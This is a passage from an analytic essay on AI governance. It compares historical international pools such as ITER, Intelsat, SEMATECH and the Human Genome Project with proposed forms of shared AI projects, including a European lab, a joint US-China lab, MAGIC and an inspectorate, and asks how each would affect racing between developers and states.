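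Members of ITER, the fusion project in France, contribute mostly in kind, by having their own companies make parts and shipping them to the site. Many joined because this keeps the money at home and teaches their industries to make difficult components. All members also get access to all the results, even a state that pays only a tenth of the cost.

Paying in kind is also one reason ITER is so late. Parts made on different continents must fit together to within millimetres or less, and no manager can dismiss a supplier that a member government has chosen. In 2022 ITER announced that sections of the reactor vessel had the wrong dimensions and that cooling pipes had corroded, and both needed long repairs. The members originally expected to switch the machine on in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's management presented in 2024, research starts in 2034, and experiments with the fuel a power station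 would use start in 2039. The construction estimate rose from around €5 billion in 2006 to more than €20 billion by the early 2020s, and the 2024 plan added about €5 billion more. Nobody can give an exact total, because each member accounts for its own parts.

The international reactor project ITER has had very little effect on competition in fusion, because nobody had promised to stop competing. China supplies parts for ITER while building its own experimental reactors. Private companies raised billions of dollars during ITER's delays, some with the explicit aim of producing fusion power first.

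ITER shows that rivals can stay in a joint project even when relations between them are very bad. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. But commercial fusion was decades away when the members signed, so none of them risked much by sharing. Few governments now see advanced AI as that distant or that safe to share. Delays like ITER's would also hurt an AI pool far more. A reactor part is still usable if it arrives eight years late, but a chip that old is close to useless for training a frontier model. A compute pool that let members contribute in kind would need to reject late or outdated hardware, a rule ITER's members would never have accepted.

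### Intelsat

Intelsat built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. It is the most interesting comparison for AI because it was commercial and strategically important, and one country was far ahead of the rest in the technology. Most of what follows comes from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

The project began as part of the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. One answer was to build a global satellite system, a field in which the Americans were ahead. The American government also wanted to stop AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, from building its own network. AT&T would probably have served the profitable routes to Europe and ignored poorer countries, which the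 government wanted to win over before the Soviet Union did.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company under some government influence, and told it to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for a shared satellite system. Members put in capital and paid for the capacity they used. In return they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to technical information and a share of the contracts if their companies could match the best price and quality. COMSAT ran the system and hired outside companies to build the satellites. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised their technology wasn't good enough and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

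Votes in Intelsat depended on each member's use of the system, which the members at first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed some allied votes. The allies accepted the American majority partly because the arrangement was temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and provided for COMSAT to hand over management.

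For more than a decade Intelsat had almost no competition in international satellite communications. The interim agreements barred members from setting up regional systems, and the American government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to new cables. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Intelsat gradually lost its monopoly as countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took most of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices. The Cold War was over by then, so the American government had less interest in subsidising goodwill, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

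Intelsat suppressed competition for a while, whereas CERN and ITER did not suppress it among their members' own industries. Intelsat could do this because the United States, which led in the technology, wanted the arrangement and controlled the launch rockets, and the other countries could not build an alternative. The agreement broke down once others could build satellites and lay better cables. Similarly, a single AI project that depended on a bottleneck in advanced chips would probably last about as long as that bottleneck.

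It's less clear that Intelsat ended a race. Without it, AT&T would probably have had a monopoly, so the pool replaced one prospective monopolist with another, more public-spirited one. There was no group of well-matched companies racing towards the same goal, as there is in AI now. Intelsat was also never meant to ease rivalry with the Soviet Union.

Forethought gives several reasons to use Intelsat as a model for an AGI project. AGI, like satellites, would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses, whereas CERN does pure science and the Manhattan Project built a weapon. Any AI project would also have to persuade the leading country to share control when it could go ahead alone. The United States agreed to do so in Intelsat because it benefited from the partnership and kept most of the votes. The members signed within two years of the American law because they were few and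 left the hardest questions for later. Intelsat also changed the direction of the technology. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, but Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, so poorer countries and the American military could use simpler stations. An AI project might similarly steer development towards safer systems.

Forethought doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly better than the other models, or that an international project is a good idea at all. (It later worked the comparison up into a proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).) It also lists several places where the likeness fails:

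- The stakes are much larger. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could make the second figure look small.
- AGI would matter far more to armed forces. Even with satellites, militaries built their own classified systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them.
- Governments developed much of the satellite technology themselves. Private companies lead in AI and own nearly all the chips.
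- The United States depends more on its allies this time, especially on Taiwan for making chips and the Netherlands for the machines that make them. That gives the allies a better bargaining position, but it could also slow the talks.

Forethought thinks that none of these obstacles is fatal, and that larger benefits may make agreement easier because even a small share of an enormous gain is worth having. That is true if everyone expects to receive their share, but a state that fears what its partner might do with AGI will not be satisfied with a share of the gains. Private ownership is also a more serious obstacle than Forethought allows. Congress could shut AT&T out of satellites before the company had a satellite network, whereas an Intelsat for AI would have to displace companies that already have the models, customers and data centres.

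### SEMATECH

Of the five projects, SEMATECH is the closest to a pool among competing companies, and the only one whose effect on competitors' spending economists have tried to measure. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola, formed it in 1987 to improve their manufacturing because they were losing market share to Japanese producers. The Department of Defense, which worried about relying on foreign chips, paid almost half of the annual budget of about $200 million.

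Each member of SEMATECH paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas, for six months to two and a half years. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and it did not limit how much members spent on their own research. It admitted only American-owned companies and turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary. At first, companies that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. SEMATECH dropped this rule in 1991 after non-members and equipment makers protested.

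In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two explanations of what such a consortium does. Under the commitment explanation, companies hesitate to pay for research that also helps their rivals, so they bind themselves to pay for it together, and total spending rises. Under the sharing explanation, companies that had each been doing the same work do it once together and spend less. Members paid in about $100 million a year, so commitment could have raised their spending by at most that amount, while sharing could have lowered it by more.

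Members of a shared research pool can cut their own research spending by more than they pay in. If fourteen equal members each contribute 1 percent of sales and the government matches every dollar, the pool spends the equivalent of 28 percent of one member's sales. If a tenth of that work replaces research a member would otherwise have done itself, the member can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales, a net saving of 1.8 percent after its fee.

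Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales at 71 American semiconductor companies, six of which belonged to SEMATECH for some or all of its first years. The members' average rose from 10.5 percent to 11.4 percent after 1988, and the non-members' from 7.4 percent to 11.3 percent. After adjusting for each company's spending the year before, its age, lasting differences between companies and industry-wide swings, they found that membership was associated with a share 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower. A difference of 1.4 points would mean that the members in the sample saved about $300 million in 1991 and that the industry's research spending was 9 percent lower than it would have been.

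This supports sharing, but it doesn't show that the members competed less. In Irwin and Klenow's model, the shared work replaces research that companies would have done anyway, and the value of one more dollar of private research stays the same. Each company therefore ends up with as much useful research as before and pays less for it. If the same held for AI, developers would race just as fast while spending less. The members' profits also rose relative to those of other companies, by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales on most estimates, which gave them more money to spend as they chose.

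The estimate is shaky. It compares members only with non-members, so the result would look the same if outsiders had spent more to keep up. Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen past and present members. Of the five that answered, three reported no effect on their total research spending and two reported a reduction. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, later obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published figures. When they reran one estimate, a fall of about 1 percentage point shrank to a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 companies turned out not to make semiconductors directly. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, and the estimates became less precise, if anything. They concluded, without much confidence, that SEMATECH probably did reduce its members' research spending somewhat.

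Flamm and Wang's criticism of the theory matters more for AI. Shared research might complement a company's own work rather than replace it. Suppose two companies each need preliminary research costing 90 before they can start a project that costs 30 and brings in 110. Each would lose 10 by working alone, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 75 in total and makes a profit of 35, so both go ahead. Pooling has then created two competing projects where there were none. (The numbers are invented, but Flamm and Wang make the same argument in general form.) They add that even if pooling does save money, the higher profits may attract new companies, whose spending would offset part of the saving. A compute pool could start a race between AI developers through either effect.

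Members could leave with two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to funding equipment makers, which received about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. Small companies disliked the fee, which weighed most heavily on those with sales below $100 million. But Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million for an annual contribution of about $17 million, and when the government subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members increased their contributions. Flamm and Wang regard it as the one certain fact about SEMATECH that companies that had to pay for it themselves decided it was worth the money.

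Japan's joint chip projects of the late 1970s helped inspire SEMATECH, which in turn inspired new Japanese consortia in the 1990s. The next generation of factories was becoming too expensive for one country's industry. SEMATECH began to work with foreign companies in 1995, and by the early 2000s five of its thirteen members were foreign. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* describes chip makers worldwide as collaborating on manufacturing while shifting their competition to product design and software.

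That shift was possible because chip makers could share manufacturing methods, such as a better way to etch silicon, and still sell different chips. SEMATECH also focused on practical work, with about 80 percent of its research money going to projects meant to yield usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. AI developers could probably share security methods or tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way. Sharing compute for training is different because a better training run produces a better product.

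### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. The American government paid for most of it, and the other main funder was the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and later China also took part. The laboratories joined because the work was too big for any one of them and was easy to divide by giving each a stretch of the genome.

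In February 1996 the heads of the main laboratories in the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put new stretches of DNA sequence into public databases, ideally within 24 hours, and not to seek patents on them. This kept the laboratories from hoarding results or duplicating each other's work. It also let anyone in the world use the data at once, including anyone who wanted to compete with the project.

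In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the maker of the leading sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for a fraction of the public project's cost. Celera planned to break the whole genome into fragments and reassemble them by computer, whereas the public project mapped the genome first and then sequenced it piece by piece. The company would sell subscriptions to its database and seek patents on some genes.

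The public side sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust announced a large increase in funding for its laboratory near Cambridge. In the autumn the American leaders brought the finish forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, and the following March they moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. They had previously put accuracy first, but because a rival might finish before them, they now planned to publish a version with many gaps and errors and correct it later.

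The public Human Genome Project and Celera discussed working together, but the talks broke down by March 2000, largely because Celera wanted to control how others could use the combined data. In June, President Clinton brought both to the White House to announce their drafts together. They published separately in February 2001, and the public project finished its full version in April 2003. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's assembly had relied heavily on their data. Celera's scientists rejected this, though nobody disputes that Celera used the public sequence while the public project had no access to Celera's.

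The release rule had opposing effects on competition. It made the race closer by lowering Celera's costs, since the company could add each day's public data to its own. But it also reduced what Celera could earn by winning, because a subscription to the genome is worth much less once most of it is free. Celera gave up on that business within a few years and put its sequence in the public domain in 2005. Immediate publication slows the race in Gan's model only because every developer publishes, whereas in the genome race the public project published everything and Celera used what it needed.

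Most people are glad that there was a race to sequence the human genome, because the sequence arrived two years early and the errors in the draft harmed nobody. AGI built early and carelessly could do serious harm. A public AI pool that published its methods daily could also end up funding the work of its fastest competitor.

### When pooling changed competition

Three of the five pools faced or followed rival pools abroad: CERN and Dubna, Intelsat and Intersputnik, and SEMATECH and the Japanese consortia before and after it. This pattern suggests that if an AI pool leaves out a major power, a rival pool is likely to form. The influence of one pool on the next is well documented for the chip makers, but in the other two cases the timing doesn't prove that one pool led to the other.

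| Precedent | What members pooled | What happened to competition | Conditions that seem to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Money for accelerators | Fell among European states; continued with other blocs | No state could afford the machine alone, and second place cost little |
| ITER | Reactor parts and results | Little change | Commercial use was distant, and members kept their own programmes |
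| Intelsat | Capital, satellites, technical information | Fell sharply for over a decade, then returned | The leader wanted a pool, followers had no alternative, and the rules barred rival systems |
| SEMATECH | Money, engineers, manufacturing research | Less duplicated research, probably; rivalry in products continued | Members could separate shared methods from the products they sold |
| Human Genome Project | Sequencing work and data | Fell among the public laboratories; sharpened once Celera entered | An outsider could use the pool's data without sharing its own |

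## Choosing a form: facility, laboratory or single project

A designer must first decide whether other developers may keep building frontier models once the pool exists, and whether the pool will build models itself or only lend resources to those who do. Intelsat's members agreed not to set up regional rivals, but ITER's members made no such promise. Proposals for AI differ in the same way, though this is rarely clear from their names.

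A shared facility asks the least of participants, because it only lends resources and leaves everyone free to keep building AI. The European Union already has small facilities called AI Factories. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, an institutional blueprint from early 2025, calls them valuable for start-ups and academic research but too small for frontier work. Compute investment in a single factory was capped at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, when private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. The factories also had no targeted research strategy. These limits matter little if the aim is to help university laboratories, but they do matter if it is to influence the leading companies, because a facility of this size has nothing those companies need and no power to restrain them.

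### A laboratory beside the market

The Centre itself proposes a laboratory that would train models while the companies continue their own work. Its mission would be trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would study how models work inside and how to make them reliable, scale up promising approaches, develop applications for social problems, and improve the hardware. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as they did at ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams would do the work that requires secrecy or a quick exchange of ideas.

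For the legal form, the Centre favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can already create under Article 187 of the TFEU, one of its two main treaties. Nobody would have to negotiate a new treaty. The first members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Tiered membership could let others join later without giving them access to sensitive technology. The Centre estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and the laboratory would earn some by licensing technology and renting out compute.

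A research body like this can't forbid a company to train a model, so it could slow a race only by setting an example or by producing safety methods that others adopt. The Centre also wants it to make Europe more competitive from the start and to be capable of advancing the world's most powerful systems "one day". With these aims, the laboratory would be a late entrant to the race. The harm from one more entrant might be small, as in the spending contest where a sixth developer raised the total from 80 to 83.3. But a government that expects the laboratory to slow the race needs a reason to think that rivals would use its safety research rather than just try to stay ahead of the laboratory.

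Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, are more worried about dependence than about racing. They write for "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and chips but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese systems, but the supplier might copy the country's data, hold back the best models or cut off access. Or it can limit its use of frontier AI, and its economy and armed forces will fall behind. The paper compares importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national champions and forming a partnership. It concludes that only a partnership would be competitive, independent and affordable.

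The partnership would have a few core sites rather than one for each member. Countries would contribute money, compute, data or people, and could receive licensing rights in proportion. Companies in member countries would get cheap, guaranteed access to the shared models and could concentrate on adapting them. This could reduce competition among the members' own developers, because fewer of them would need to train large models from scratch. A company such as France's Mistral would have to decide whether it still wanted to. Abecassis and colleagues don't prescribe how the members should license or release the models, so the effect on local developers is uncertain.

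Their case that the partnership could reach the frontier is weaker than their case for wanting it. By their figures, in October 2025 the United States had AI compute equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 14 times the 79,000 that the other G7 countries had together. They accept that the partnership couldn't match American spending soon, but point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who emigrated long ago and may not want to return, so it is an upper limit on how many of them the partnership could recruit.

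Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could be useful without dominating the frontier, because it would give its members more weight in negotiations over AI rules, and a better-trained workforce even if its models fell short. They also hope for a "race-to-the-top", in which other developers become more responsible in order to keep researchers who might leave for the partnership. That could happen if enough researchers would change jobs over safety, but companies could also respond by paying them more.

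A Public AI brief (2025) by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle proposes a similar plan for an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private frontier laboratory. The name is more accurate than "CERN for AI". France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom set up Airbus to compete with Boeing, partly because they didn't want an American monopoly in jet airliners, and Airbus now has most of the market. That was good for airlines and their passengers, but it didn't reduce the competitive pressure on Boeing.

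Brundage describes a more ambitious laboratory. It would begin as a small coalition of companies and countries, operating alongside other developers, and become the leading developer over time. Its members would first build highly secure chips and data centres together. Next they would pool safety research, test one another's models for dangerous behaviour, and agree on rules for building more powerful ones. They would combine compute, engineers and technical secrets only after these steps, with the aim of taking AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would spread the benefits, for example by giving people around the world access to smaller versions of the models.

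He puts security first because otherwise outsiders, including reckless ones, would probably steal whatever capabilities the members had pooled. The eventual lead matters because the coalition could stop for six months to fix a problem if no outsider could catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. The precipice model supports this, since a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety.

The lead comes near the end of the plan, and the danger may come sooner. Brundage proposes no freeze on capabilities while the members work on security and safety, so companies could keep racing during that time. He also expects progress to speed up once they pool their resources. Compute would move from safety research to capability research, and the companies would learn from each other because their secrets overlap only partly. He thinks even a fairly reckless version of this plan might be safer than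 scaling up without much preparation, but that judgement would be wrong if regulation could slow the separate companies instead.

### A laboratory shared by rivals

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a joint lab to make the race between the two countries pointless. They worry that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military technology might attack before its rival's advantage became permanent. Disarmament seems unrealistic to them because a country that gave up frontier AI would also lose the medicines and economic growth it expected AI to bring, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals.

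Their alternative relies on software being easy to copy. When one country develops a better model, it can give the other a copy, so the other catches up. If both always have the best model, neither gains by developing it first. This makes the winner's and loser's payoffs equal in the condition that Abraham and colleagues derive for a prisoner's dilemma, so the temptation to accelerate falls to zero.

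A promise between the United States and China to share models wouldn't be credible, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world, such as a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would offer the highest pay and the most compute. It would train one base model and produce an American and a Chinese version. The countries would also divide inference compute, the chips that run finished models, roughly equally, because a model is of limited use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

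Even if the joint laboratory were the best in the world, a country could still get ahead of it through secret work. Sharing the joint model makes honest racing pointless, but it also makes cheating easier, because a secret national laboratory could start from that model and its government could probably learn much of how it was made. Suppose the joint laboratory has 80 percent of the two countries' training compute, each country keeps 10 percent for itself, and progress is proportional to compute. In a year the joint laboratory gains 8 points of capability, while a national laboratory working alone would gain 1. If the national laboratory can add its own improvement to the joint model, its country reaches 9 while the other has 8. These numbers are invented, and real improvements may not add up so neatly.

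The central question is whether a lead of one point matters. If small leads have no military value, the secret laboratory is a waste of money, but the original race was also less dangerous than Goldstein and Salib believe. If AI can automate AI research, a small lead might grow very quickly. Dividing inference compute equally would then be fair but risky, because each country could use its half to run thousands of automated researchers on a private project.

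Brundage warns of a related danger, that a member with a secret project could use its vote to delay the joint project until its own has caught up. He would guard against this through the voting rules, perhaps by having randomly chosen people make some decisions. That would protect the joint project from sabotage, but it wouldn't find the secret one. To find it, each country would need to know what the other was doing in its large data centres. If they could agree to the inspections this requires, they might be able to agree on limits without a joint laboratory.

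The merger also leaves out most of the companies. Even if OpenAI and DeepSeek joined, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would still want to sell better models than OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib expect frontier AI to become so expensive that developers may eventually need governments to invest, which would give governments some influence over which developers continue. Until then, the proposal, which is aimed at competition between states, would have little effect on competition between companies.

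### An exclusive project

A designer who wants to end both contests has to forbid outside development. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They think inspecting finished models is too late because a system might become dangerous during training, so someone has to watch the training and be able to stop it.

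Signatory states would require cloud providers to block any training run outside MAGIC above a limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10^24 arithmetic operations. The states would later track chips and refuse to export them to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to redesign them so that it could prove them safe. It would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded.

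All of MAGIC's signatories would share its benefits. The first would be scientific results such as new medicines, which cost little or nothing to share with one more country. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also divide the profits. Starting with the benefits that are easiest to share is sensible, but governments would give up their own frontier AI at the beginning and then wait a long time for them.

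Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on compute works only while compute is a good guide to capability, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $1 million in 2027, and many more people could afford to train it. One 2023 estimate was that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably around 30, had enough compute for frontier training. Inspectors can monitor 30 organisations, but would struggle if falling costs raised the number to thousands.

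A central institution might also be bad at safety research, which benefits from groups trying different approaches. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories that each set their own scientific direction, though more sites would be harder to secure. Like CERN's two detector teams, these laboratories could check one another's work.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which the world phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The comparison is encouraging about treaties but less so about AI, because manufacturers could switch to safer chemicals that did the same job. Today's models have no comparable substitute, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the safer designs they have in mind couldn't compete with conventional models given more compute. They deliberately don't address whether states would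 agree to the ban, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few others might start with national moratoria.

William MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought, outlines a single project for a world in which the United States insists on staying in charge. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy in later. The United States would keep a majority of the votes. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, because being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI was improving very fast.

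Non-members would share in the profits if they remained in "good standing", which means not carrying out large training runs without permission and not attacking members. The draft treaty reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally between countries and half by population. If China stayed out but followed the rules, it would get about 1 percent of the profits. It would also get access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. For a small country with no hope of building AGI, this could be an excellent deal. China might reasonably value the sovereignty promise more than the money, and wonder how it could enforce that promise against a project with the world's most powerful AI.

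MacAskill calls his proposal tentative and says he has become more hesitant about it since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will accelerate less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people want. If either is true, a temporary monopoly would be less useful but would still add bureaucracy and concentrate power.

### Restricting only the dangerous capabilities

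A ban on all large training runs would also prevent people from building useful models. MacAskill criticises his own earlier proposals for this reason in a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at certain capabilities. The main one is automating AI research, including chip design, and another is helping to make engineered pathogens. He singles out automated research because it could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and leave people too little time to respond.

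Companies could train other large models, and governments would encourage the ones that help people deal with fast change. His examples include AI that forecasts new risks, analyses policies or finds agreements that would benefit both sides. Governments could pay for these through grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy them. The project might build some of them itself.

This should make outsiders less eager to race. They would already have many of the benefits of advanced AI, so they would gain less by developing their own and risk more by breaking the rules. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this raises the payoff to the country that doesn't win. Companies would also have less reason to oppose the project, since they could still do advanced research and sell it.

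The problem is enforcing the rule. MacAskill argues that few organisations can afford such large training runs, so the project could audit each of them and place supervisors inside the companies. He compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without a complete list of the ways to commit it. But a fraudster usually has to do something that honest traders don't, whereas a company with no dishonest intention may train a model to write excellent software for banks and in doing so train it to write much of the software an AI laboratory needs. MacAskill acknowledges that outsiders might add prohibited abilities to a permitted model with a little further training.

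His two notes also leave the breadth of the ban somewhat unclear. In the summary of his proposal, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty instead lets members train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's suggested limit, if the project approves and can verify that the model won't meaningfully automate AI research. That would disrupt companies much less, but the project would have to predict each model's abilities before its developer trained it, which nobody can yet do reliably.

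### A laboratory for safety research only

A less intrusive option is to pool resources only for research on making AI safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and others, describes an AI Safety Project with a lot of compute, strong engineers and access to leading models under agreements with their developers. The argument for public money is that companies are likely to do too little safety research, because everyone benefits from it, including those who didn't pay for it. A well-funded institution might also attract people who wouldn't otherwise work on safety.

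Ho and colleagues have two serious doubts about an international institute for safety research. Safety researchers may do their best work close to the people building the models, and moving them could leave the companies with fewer people who know when to object, though joint appointments might help. Companies may also refuse to give the institute's researchers full access to their models, because a researcher with that access might copy a model's weights or learn how to build a similar one.

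The access problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous capabilities by sending a model questions and studying its answers, without seeing its weights. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. A safety laboratory could therefore begin useful work with limited access, though it might miss problems that appear only in the newest systems.

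A laboratory also wouldn't provoke anyone, because it wouldn't build a rival product. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint, but someone still has to persuade or compel companies to use the results. Frazier thinks an international body is better suited to research on AI risks than national or local ones, and describes a cycle in which research produces recommendations, regulators put them into effect, and regulation pays for new research. A laboratory with no regulator to act on its findings would complete only part of that cycle.

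The same proposal by Ho and colleagues includes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute them to countries that lack them. Countries could receive access in return for accepting stricter rules, and a capable neutral group of states might make falling behind in a race between great powers less frightening. But spreading powerful general-purpose models could also spread the means to do harm. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, but these may be the states whose racing matters most.

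### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some critics would prefer an inspection body to another laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on LessWrong, favours one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It argues that governments can reach agreements before scientists solve the technical problems. Governments first agreed to protect the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention, then adopted controls in the Montreal Protocol and tightened them as experts reviewed the evidence. On this view, technical work on AI should likewise follow a political agreement.

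This is a good objection to a public laboratory that operates alongside private companies. If the leading companies don't slow down, a new laboratory will start behind them and spend most of its money trying to catch up. Inspectors could work at the frontier from the start because they would visit the companies already there. They could also give each developer a way to know that the others are holding back, which the models of racing suggest is missing.

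Inspectors need rules to enforce. Without an agreed limit, they could report that a company was training a very large model, but the company would have broken no rule. Ho and colleagues expect states to hesitate over strict agreements because they fear that others will cheat secretly and that inspectors will learn their secrets. Negotiators produced a workable inspection system for chemical weapons but not for biological weapons. Large AI data centres are easier to find than a small biology laboratory, which would help inspectors for as long as frontier training needs such centres.

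Any serious single project also needs an inspectorate. The members of MAGIC and of MacAskill's project would have to verify that nobody was exceeding the compute limit, and Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would need inspection to rule out secret work. For these three plans, the disagreement is about whether to start with inspection or the joint project. Starting with inspection makes sense because it remains useful if the joint project never happens, whereas a project can't secure a monopoly if it can't detect rivals. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* allows an exception for a credible plan that combined a pause with joint development by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but cites the failure of these companies' representatives to hold hands at the summit in Delhi as a sign of how poorly they cooperate.

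### Comparing the forms

The table compares the proposals. The last column is a judgement based on the arguments above, since no government has yet tried most of these forms.

| Form | Members | May others build frontier models? | Prize-sharing | Competition it would touch | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facility | EU states and their partners | Yes | None; users keep their gains | Unequal access between small and large developers | Too small to matter, or adds competitors at the frontier |
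| European laboratory | EU and EEA states, with partners such as the UK and Canada | Yes | Technology licences and support for new companies | Duplicated work within Europe | Spends its money catching up |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized countries with strong AI research | Yes | Cheap access and licences, possibly by contribution | Duplicated work among members; dependence on the US and China | Falls behind as costs rise |
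| Brundage's coalition | A growing group of companies and countries | Yes, but eventually from far behind | Worldwide access; commercial terms undecided | Between companies first, then states | Members keep racing before they merge |
| Joint US–China laboratory | The US and China | Yes, but a better secret model defeats the purpose | Same base model and similar inference compute | Between the two states | A secret project builds on the shared model |
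| MAGIC | All willing states | No, above a compute limit | Scientific results, then profits, for signatories | Between companies and between states | A major state stays out, or cheaper training defeats the limit |
| MacAskill's project | The US and eight allies, then others | Only with permission | Profits by investment, with 10 percent of equity for countries in good standing | Between companies in member countries; with China only if it cooperates | China treats it as a bid for dominance |
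| AI Safety Project | Governments, companies and civil society groups concerned about risk | Yes | Public safety findings; licences for other inventions | Indirect, by making caution cheaper | Companies withhold their models or ignore the findings |
| Inspectorate | States that accept common limits | Yes, within the limits | None needed, though access can reward members | Between companies or states, depending on who joins | States agree on no limits to inspect |

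RAND recommends using Porter's five forces to decide which kind of CERN for AI would be most valuable. For the forms compared here, the framework is most useful for analysing suppliers and substitutes. Any institution that trains frontier models has to buy chips from very few suppliers. Brundage notes that even companies that want more secure chips have little influence over Nvidia, because demand for its products is so high. An exclusive project would be a far more important customer and might get the security features it wanted, while a European laboratory would be one buyer among many. The laboratory would also face good substitutes, since a hospital could buy an American model instead of using the laboratory's trustworthy one. An exclusive project would not have that problem unless its ban failed. It would then face new entrants that have had time to improve their algorithms in secret.

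The framework doesn't measure danger, so a designer shouldn't use it alone. An institution with no competitors and grateful suppliers would score very well as a business, but those same conditions would make it the hardest to control.

A designer should also consider how easily members could change the form later. A shared facility can add a safety laboratory, and a safety laboratory can gain inspection powers if governments agree. A merger is much harder to undo, because the companies will have combined their secrets and dispersed their teams. To leave room for later changes, MacAskill's draft treaty makes its arrangements temporary, as Intelsat's interim agreements did, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, however, AGI would probably exist, and the country with the most control over it would have even less reason to give any up.

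## Getting the leading developers and rival states to join

University laboratories and countries without advanced chips give up very little by joining a pool and may gain a great deal. But a pool slows the race between AI developers only if the leading developers join, and they have the most to lose by doing so.

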